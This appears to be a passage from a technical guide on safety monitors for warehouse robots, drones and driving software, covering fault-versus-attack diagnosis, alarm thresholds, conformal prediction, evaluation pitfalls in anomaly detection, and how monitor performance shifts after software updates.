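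Operators need to tell faults from attacks because plants respond to them differently. After a fault, the process often keeps running while maintenance staff replace a part or switch to a spare line. After an attack, a plant may shut down for hours, which wastes production if the cause was actually a fault. But if staff treat an attack as a fault, the intruder stays in the system.

Ahmed and colleagues suggest several ways to tell an attack from a broken sensor, but don't test them in the paper. The most promising is to combine process data with network data, because a man-in-the-middle attack leaves traces in the traffic that a broken sensor doesn't. The water-testbed comparison published two years later supports this, since adding physical data to network traffic roughly doubled the score for recognising such attacks.

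Cause and effect can also help identify suspicious readings. An inlet valve that sticks shut makes the flow sensor behind it read zero, but a failed flow sensor doesn't stop the valve from working. A false flow reading with a matching false valve position is therefore more suspicious than either alone, because a single broken sensor wouldn't produce both.

The paper's suggestion that faults are sudden and brief while attacks last longer is less reliable. Faults such as drift and wear can last for months, and an attacker who knows the rule can imitate a brief fault. On the warehouse robot, the log would often be more useful than the duration for finding the cause. A laser that starts reading 10 cm too long just after someone changes its calibration file needs a different investigation from one that does so just after the robot hits a rack. In both cases, the robot should slow down or stop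 without waiting for the investigation.

### Tracing a drone crash to the code

A crash can also come from an ordinary programming mistake, which the usual flight logs may not be enough to find. *RESAM* (2022) reports that drone pilots often struggle to interpret their logs and post them on forums for experts to diagnose. Even experts are limited by these logs, which record the drone's motion and its controllers' targets but not which parts of the program ran.

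Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *From Control Model to Program*, present MAYDAY, a system that records both. It is for errors in the way a program implements flight control, such as accepting a dangerous setting. The investigation has three steps:

1. MAYDAY searches the control log for the first controller whose target and actual value moved apart.
2. It works out whether the trouble entered through a sensor reading, a control setting or the flight mission.
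3. It follows the affected variables backwards through the program record and lists the pieces of code that handled them.

In one case, after a drone picked up a package, an operator increased the setting that determines how strongly the drone reacts to an error in its speed. The change came at cycle 13,938 of the control loop. The drone flew straight without trouble because its speed error was almost zero. It made a scheduled turn at cycle 20,858, its speed began to depart from its target around cycle 23,267, and it became unstable and crashed. MAYDAY traced the problem to 89 lines of code, where the researchers found that the program never checked whether the new setting was within a safe range.

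In another case, the operator slowed a drone to 15 cm/s to film the ground, and it then did not respond to any command to speed up. The program should have rejected any speed below 20 cm/s, but it compared this minimum with the current speed limit instead of the requested limit. The drone followed its internal target accurately throughout, so a residual based on that target would have stayed near zero. Comparing the operator's logged commands with the drone's speed would have shown the failure at once.

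The researchers tested MAYDAY on ten simulated accidents that involved real bugs in ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot. Each time, it narrowed the search to a set of 7 to 50 blocks of code (22 to 137 lines) that included the bug. A comparison method that had the source code and control log, but no program record, left 4,084 to 5,425 blocks to inspect.

The extra recording was practical on a real drone. It used 3.32% of the time allowed for each task on average, and 14% at most. The program record grew by 717 kB/s, compared with 15 kB/s for the ordinary control log, so a 30-minute flight produced up to 1.3 GB of data.

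MAYDAY assumes that the logs are intact and survive the crash. It also isn't suited to falsified sensor readings, because the fault then lies outside the program. *ROCAS* (2024) points out that MAYDAY identifies a block of code rather than a specific line or setting, and that this kind of program analysis is hard to apply to self-driving cars, which rely heavily on neural networks. Georgia Tech's *Research Gets to the Core of AI Drone Crashes* (2026) announces FIRA, a tool for one part of that problem. FIRA analyses a crash to determine whether it was caused by a poisoned machine-learning model, one that somebody had deliberately corrupted.

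## Setting alarm thresholds and testing the monitor

An alarm is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. The detection delay, the reaction time and the time needed to stop must add up to less than the time from the start of the failure to the harm.

Suppose a greasy patch slows the warehouse robot by 0.10 m/s, and its next turn leaves only 30 cm of clearance beside a rack. After three seconds of slip, its position estimate is off by 30 cm. The CUSUM test, which adds up evidence from successive samples, detects this slip in 0.57 s on average. The robot then needs 0.25 s to react and 0.75 s to brake, so it stops after 1.57 s, about half the time available. A chi-squared test with the same false alarm rate takes about 14 s on average, so most of its alarms would come too late. About one CUSUM alarm in twenty takes longer than a second, and the engineer should check that the robot would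 still stop in time in those cases.

For an obstacle straight ahead, comparing distances is easier than comparing times. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) gave the monitor of a simulated car the last two seconds before a crash to brake. They based this interval on the car's top speed of 50 km/h, the reaction time and the braking distance. At top speed, the car covers 28 m in two seconds. If it brakes at 7 m/s², it stops within 14 m, which leaves 14 m, or one second, for detection and reaction. This margin exists because the car covers less ground as it slows, but adding up the times would hide it, since braking alone takes two seconds.

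### False alarms across a fleet

At an alarm threshold of 5, the CUSUM test raises one false alarm every 3.1 hours on average, which may be tolerable for one robot. A fleet of 100 robots that drive around the clock would raise about 760 false alarms a day. If each takes five minutes to check, the warehouse needs 63 hours of staff time a day.

| CUSUM threshold | False alarms a day, 100 robots | Average delay | Distance travelled before the alarm |
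|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 760 | 0.57 s | 0.68 m |
| 6 | 103 | 0.67 s | 0.80 m |
| 7 | 14 | 0.77 s | 0.92 m |
| 8 | 2 | 0.87 s | 1.04 m |

Each step up in the threshold (the table's first column) removes about six out of seven false alarms and delays detection by a tenth of a second. Raising the threshold from 5 to 7 adds 0.2 s, or 24 cm of travel, which is well within the three-second budget. If the fleet has two real slips a day, this change raises the share of alarms that are real from about one in 380 to one in eight.

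The monitor can also respond in two stages, slowing the robot at a threshold of 5 and stopping it at 7. A false alarm at the lower threshold then delays the robot by a few seconds and needs no attention from staff.

These figures depend on assumptions about the noise, so it is safer to set the threshold from recorded runs.

### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction is a way to set a threshold from examples without assuming any particular distribution of noise. The engineer chooses a target for the share of healthy runs that may trigger an alarm, such as 5%, and then works as follows:

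1. Record 99 successful runs that played no part in building the monitor.
2. Give each run one score, the highest value that the monitor's alarm signal reached during the run.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Set the threshold at the 95th score, and raise an alarm if a new run exceeds it.

The method works because a new healthy run is like the other 99, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in the top five, which has a probability of 5%. In general, with n runs and a target false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest score.

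With fewer than 19 runs, this position lies beyond the end of the list, and no threshold can guarantee the 5% target. A lower target needs more runs. If the fleet makes 20,000 trips a day, a 5% target allows 1,000 false alarms a day. Lowering that to 14 a day means a target of 0.07%, which requires at least 1,428 successful runs.

The 5% false alarm rate is also an average over the sets of 99 runs that the engineer might have recorded. For any one set, the true rate has a 90% chance of being between 2% and 9%. Recording more runs narrows this range.

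Seligmann and colleagues use conformal thresholds for the two measures in VLA-FAIL. They keep each threshold constant throughout a run because some of their tasks vary too much in length for a time-varying threshold. Either measure can trigger an alarm, so two measures with a 5% false-alarm target each could flag up to 10% of healthy runs. To stay below 5% overall, the engineer can give each measure a target of 2.5%.

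The guarantee fails if new runs differ from the recorded ones. Worn wheels, a resurfaced floor, heavier pallets or a software update can raise the scores of healthy runs. Longer trips also raise them, because the signal has more time to reach a high value by chance. Ninety-nine runs from one afternoon are a poor sample, since they share a floor, load and temperature. An engineer who tries twenty versions of the monitor on the same runs and keeps the one with the lowest threshold also breaks the guarantee and needs fresh runs to set the final threshold.

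A simple check is to keep counting false alarms. With a target false-alarm rate of 5%, 200 healthy runs should trigger about ten alarms, so 25 would suggest that conditions have changed. A drop to zero also deserves attention, because the sensor may have stopped updating.

Conformal prediction limits only the false alarm rate. If the target is 5%, a monitor that produced random scores would meet it but catch only about 5% of failures, so the engineer still has to measure what share of real or staged failures the monitor detects.

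### Are physical data worth their cost?

A fair test of whether using both kinds of data improves detection requires three versions of the monitor: one that uses only the action log, one that uses only physical data, and one that uses both. All three must be tested on the same events. The engineer should set their thresholds from the same healthy runs and to the same false alarm rate. Otherwise, the combined version might catch more failures only because it raises more alarms. Each version should also get the same effort in design and tuning.

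The table gives invented results for 20 events of each kind, at a false alarm rate of one in 100 healthy runs.

| Hazard | Log only | Physical data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved trip | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Wheel slip | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Dropped load | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| Blocked aisle | 8 | 19 | 19 |
| All 80 events | 28 | 43 | 75 |

The dropped loads show why the test needs all three versions. With physical data alone, the monitor catches only the six pallets that fell while the robot was driving. When the robot is standing still, the monitor needs the log to distinguish a dropped pallet from one the robot put down on purpose. Testing just the log-only and combined versions would lead us to attribute all 18 detections to the sensors, although 12 of them also need the log.

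Because the versions face the same events, the engineer can count the events that only one of them catches. The version using both sources caught 12 dropped loads that the version using physical data alone missed, and missed none that the other caught. If the two versions were equally good, a split this one-sided would occur in about one in 2,000 tests. The sensitivity of the version using both sources is less certain, because catching 18 out of 20 dropped loads is compatible with a true value anywhere from 68% to 99%.

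To work out whether the sensors pay for themselves, the engineer weights these results by how often each hazard occurs. If the engineer expects 40 slips, 10 dropped loads and 400 blocked aisles a year in the warehouse, adding physical data to the log would catch about an additional 36 slips, 9 dropped loads and 220 blocked aisles. The engineer can then compare the harm avoided with the price of the sensors, storage and staff time. Repeating the test with one sensor removed at a time shows which sensors contribute.

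Published comparisons rarely include all three versions. Müller and colleagues tested classifiers for a water testbed on network traffic alone and on traffic plus physical data, and adding the physical data improved the results. They report that the earlier paper that introduced their dataset compared traffic with physical data but never combined them. The two papers also divided the recordings differently, so their results can't be used together as a three-way comparison.

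How a test divides its recordings can matter more than the choice of monitor. Suppose a leak lasts a minute and the engineer randomly assigns three quarters of all seconds to training. For a given test second, there is then a 94% chance that the second just before or just after it is in the training data. Neighboring seconds are nearly identical, so a monitor can score well by fitting the details of this leak and still miss the next one. Müller and colleagues found this error, called data leakage, in several earlier studies, including the one that introduced their dataset. An engineer can avoid it by putting each event entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, as they did in their final test. They shuffled the seconds when choosing each classifier's settings, because some kinds of attack had too few events to divide. This may have led to worse settings, but it did not inflate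 the final scores.

### Scores that mislead

Many published detectors score high because of point adjustment, a rule that counts every moment of an anomaly as detected if the detector flags any one of them.

In a 1,000-second recording with one 100-second failure, a detector that raises an alarm in a random 2% of seconds will typically flag 2 seconds of the failure and 18 healthy seconds, for an F1 score of 0.03. Point adjustment counts all 100 seconds of the failure as detected because at least one was flagged, which raises F1 to 0.92.

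The rule rests on a sensible idea, that one timely alarm is enough for staff to respond, but it wrongly counts a long failure as 100 successes and each false alarm as a single error. If we count events instead, the random detector found one failure and raised 18 false alarms, so about one alarm in 19 was correct.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Causality Help in Multivariate Time-Series Anomaly Detection?*, measured the effect on MSL, a set of telemetry from NASA's Curiosity rover. Their detector, DeCauAE, is an autoencoder that also uses a map of which measurements influence which others. The last column shows VUS-ROC, a measure of how well a detector ranks anomalous moments above normal ones. It widens the edges of each anomaly by different amounts and averages the results, so a slightly early or late alarm still earns some credit.

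| Method | Point-adjusted F1 | Plain F1 | VUS-ROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral residual | 0.914 | 0.245 | 0.558 |
| PCA | 0.907 | 0.385 | 0.585 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.892 | 0.323 | 0.589 |
| Random scores | 0.874 | 0.199 | not given |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.868 | 0.357 | 0.679 |
| DeCauAE | 0.857 | 0.351 | 0.652 |
| Isolation forest | 0.833 | 0.273 | 0.545 |

Under point adjustment, random scores beat both autoencoders, though their lead over DeCauAE could be due to chance. The ranking of methods also changes completely between point adjustment and VUS-ROC. Spectral residual, which looks for unusual patterns in a signal's frequencies, came first on all three real datasets under point adjustment but last or second to last under VUS-ROC. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) also cites evidence that rankings can shift substantially with the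 measure, the tuning and the test procedure.

For both F1 columns, the researchers also chose each threshold using the test data's labels. This is a common flaw in the field, because nobody has those labels when a monitor goes into service. *PhaseNet++* (2026), a detector for water-treatment data, avoids it by setting its threshold at the 99th percentile of scores from validation data.

To test whether the newer measures are any better, Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, ran random detectors on 250 recordings and checked how often they reached 90% of the best real detector's score. With a single attempt, they rarely did. Because researchers often run a model many times and report the best result, Lyu also took the best of 41 random attempts.

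| Measure | One random attempt | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1, which rewards alarms near an anomaly | 11% of recordings | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 60% |
| VUS-PR, based on precision and sensitivity | 2% | 8% |

Random detectors are less likely to score well on VUS-PR because anomalies are so rare. In a long recording with one short anomaly, a random detector may rank that stretch highly, and with 41 attempts one of them probably will. Its precision stays low because it ranks many healthy moments just as highly. Lyu recommends measures based on precision and asks researchers to state how many attempts they made to get a reported score. Even so, VUS-PR failed on one of the five other benchmarks. For most recordings, which of the six real detectors ranked best also depended on the measure, even among those Lyu recommends.

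An average score can hide a whole class of missed failures. In the water-testbed comparison, a monitor that labelled every second as normal would be right 83% of the time. In *Modeling Normal Is All You Need*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) divided the anomalies in three industrial testbeds into those that a simple range check on individual sensors can find and harder ones that it misses. On the harder anomalies, two well-known neural detectors, USAD and TranAD, scored between 0.30 and 0.48, while guessing would score 0.5. These detectors raise an alarm when they cannot rebuild a record accurately, but they can rebuild many faulty records accurately too. Apartsin and Aperstein's own detector also did worse on the harder anomalies, scoring 0.85 on one testbed compared with 0.95 overall.

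A test report should list each hazard separately and include a random detector and a simple method for comparison. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) recommends repeating such checks as new models and datasets appear. The simple method may be the best choice. *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025) describes recent work in which simpler models consistently beat elaborate ones once researchers had corrected for flawed evaluation.

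### Measuring delay and undetected damage

None of these scores shows whether the monitor meets the time budget. Seligmann and colleagues designed a measure that includes delay, the area under the penalised detection time curve (AUCPDT). It places the first alarm in each failed run on a scale from 0 at the start to 1 at the time limit. A missed failure counts as 1, on the assumption that everyone will notice the failure when time runs out.

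Suppose a monitor's first alarms in three failed runs come at times 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and it misses a fourth failure, which counts as 1. The average detection time is (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 1) / 4 = 0.55. A lower threshold might cut the average to 0.35 but reduce precision from 100% to 80%. AUCPDT is the area under the curve of average detection time against precision for all useful thresholds, so lower is better. A monitor that raises an alarm at the start of every run detects every failure immediately but has poor precision. In one kitchen task, VLA-FAIL's two measures both separated failed runs from successful ones perfectly, but AUCPDT was 0.25 for the movement measure and 0.20 for the feature measure.

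The measure can be computed without deciding when a failure began, which is hard to define if a robot can retry. But it can't distinguish a late alarm from a failure that started late. It also treats a miss as no worse than an alarm at the last moment, which makes sense for a cup in the wrong place but not for a collision. For the warehouse robot, the share of failures detected within the time budget is more useful.

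In 2016, Urbina and others proposed measuring how far an attacker who knows the monitor could push the machine while staying just below the alarm threshold. They plot this against the average time between false alarms. Suppose an intruder slows the robot for ten seconds and can control the speed shortfall exactly. Without triggering the CUSUM test, the intruder can make the shortfall equal to the allowance at every sample, plus an extra amount that adds up to no more than the threshold over the ten seconds.

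| Test | Time between false alarms, one robot | Largest undetected position error after 10 s |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, one sample at a time | 3.1 hours | 2.2 m |
| CUSUM, allowance 1, threshold 5 | 3.1 hours | 0.53 m |
| CUSUM, allowance 0.5, threshold 10 | 3.9 hours | 0.30 m |
| CUSUM, allowance 1, threshold 7 | 7 days | 0.54 m |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 7 gives this attacker only one more centimetre. The allowance matters far more, because the attacker benefits from it at every sample. The measure doesn't depend on which attacks the engineer thought of, but it describes a worst case, since ordinary faults don't adapt to the monitor.

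### Staged failures and silent trials

Real failures are too rare for engineers to test a monitor quickly, so they cause faults on purpose, which is called fault injection. For example, they freeze a laser reading, delay a message, scale a wheel speed or put a slippery mat on the floor. Because they know exactly when the fault began, they can measure how long the monitor takes to detect it. They can also vary the fault's size to find the smallest one the monitor detects. Altering a recording is the easiest method, but it doesn't show how the robot would react to the false reading. In a simulator or on a real robot, that reaction may make the fault easier or harder to detect.

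Injected faults can also make a monitor look better than it is if they match its assumptions. Zhang and colleagues created artificial anomalies that broke the relationships between measurements, which DeCauAE is designed to detect. It reached an F1 of 0.976 on a small simulated system, compared with 0.800 for a plain autoencoder. The advantage disappeared when the breaks were weaker than about a third of full strength. On 76 real telemetry streams, DeCauAE did slightly worse than the plain autoencoder on average. Someone other than the monitor's designer should therefore choose at least some of the faults.

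The next step is to run the monitor in parallel on working robots, where it records alarms but can't control anything. With 100 robots, one day is enough to see whether false alarms are nearer 14 or 760. Staff need to investigate each alarm before calling it false. In their framework for driverless shuttles, Perren and colleagues expect the manufacturer to establish whether each flagged event involved an actual risk or a broken traffic rule, classify it and find its causes. Estimating sensitivity takes longer because it requires enough real failures and a way to find the ones the monitor missed.

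A silent trial doesn't show whether the response to an alarm would have prevented the harm. Terrosi and colleagues tested this in simulation. They recorded each trip up to the crash, then replayed it with the monitor running but unable to brake until the last two seconds before the crash. If the monitor could have braked from the start, an early false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard, and the crash would have counted as prevented even though the monitor hadn't detected it. The method leaves out crashes that the monitor causes, for example when a car behind runs into one that brakes for no reason.

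### When the driving software improves

Terrosi and colleagues used this method to find out how a monitor's performance changes as the software it checks improves. They saved a neural network at five stages as it learned to drive in CARLA, a driving simulator. Each version drove the same 2,400 scenarios with and without an emergency-braking monitor, which used laser measurements and stayed the same throughout.

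| Traffic | Training stage | Crashes per km, no monitor | Crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

Without the monitor, the fifth version was clearly safer than the second. With the monitor, it crashed slightly more often than the second in normal traffic and 18% more often in heavy traffic. It had learned to avoid many of the hazards that the monitor was good at catching, so a larger share of the remaining hazards were too hard for the monitor to catch.

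The same could happen in the warehouse. Suppose the robot's software makes 100 dangerous mistakes a year, 80 with fallen pallets and 20 with glass doors. The monitor catches 95% of the pallet mistakes but only 10% of the glass door mistakes, and the ones it misses cause 22 collisions. An update then reduces the pallet mistakes to 10 but makes the robot drive less cautiously, which raises the glass door mistakes to 26. The software now makes about a third as many dangerous mistakes as before, but collisions rise to about 24.

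The simulated car was immature and crashed far more often than any real product would, so the experiment shows that this effect is possible but not that it is common. Even so, engineers can't assume that a monitor will miss the same share of crashes after a software update. Multiplying the fifth version's crash rate by the share of crashes the monitor missed with the second version would have underestimated the true rate of missed crashes by 39%. Engineers have to test the new software and the monitor together after every significant update. Old recordings are not enough because they contain the previous version's mistakes.
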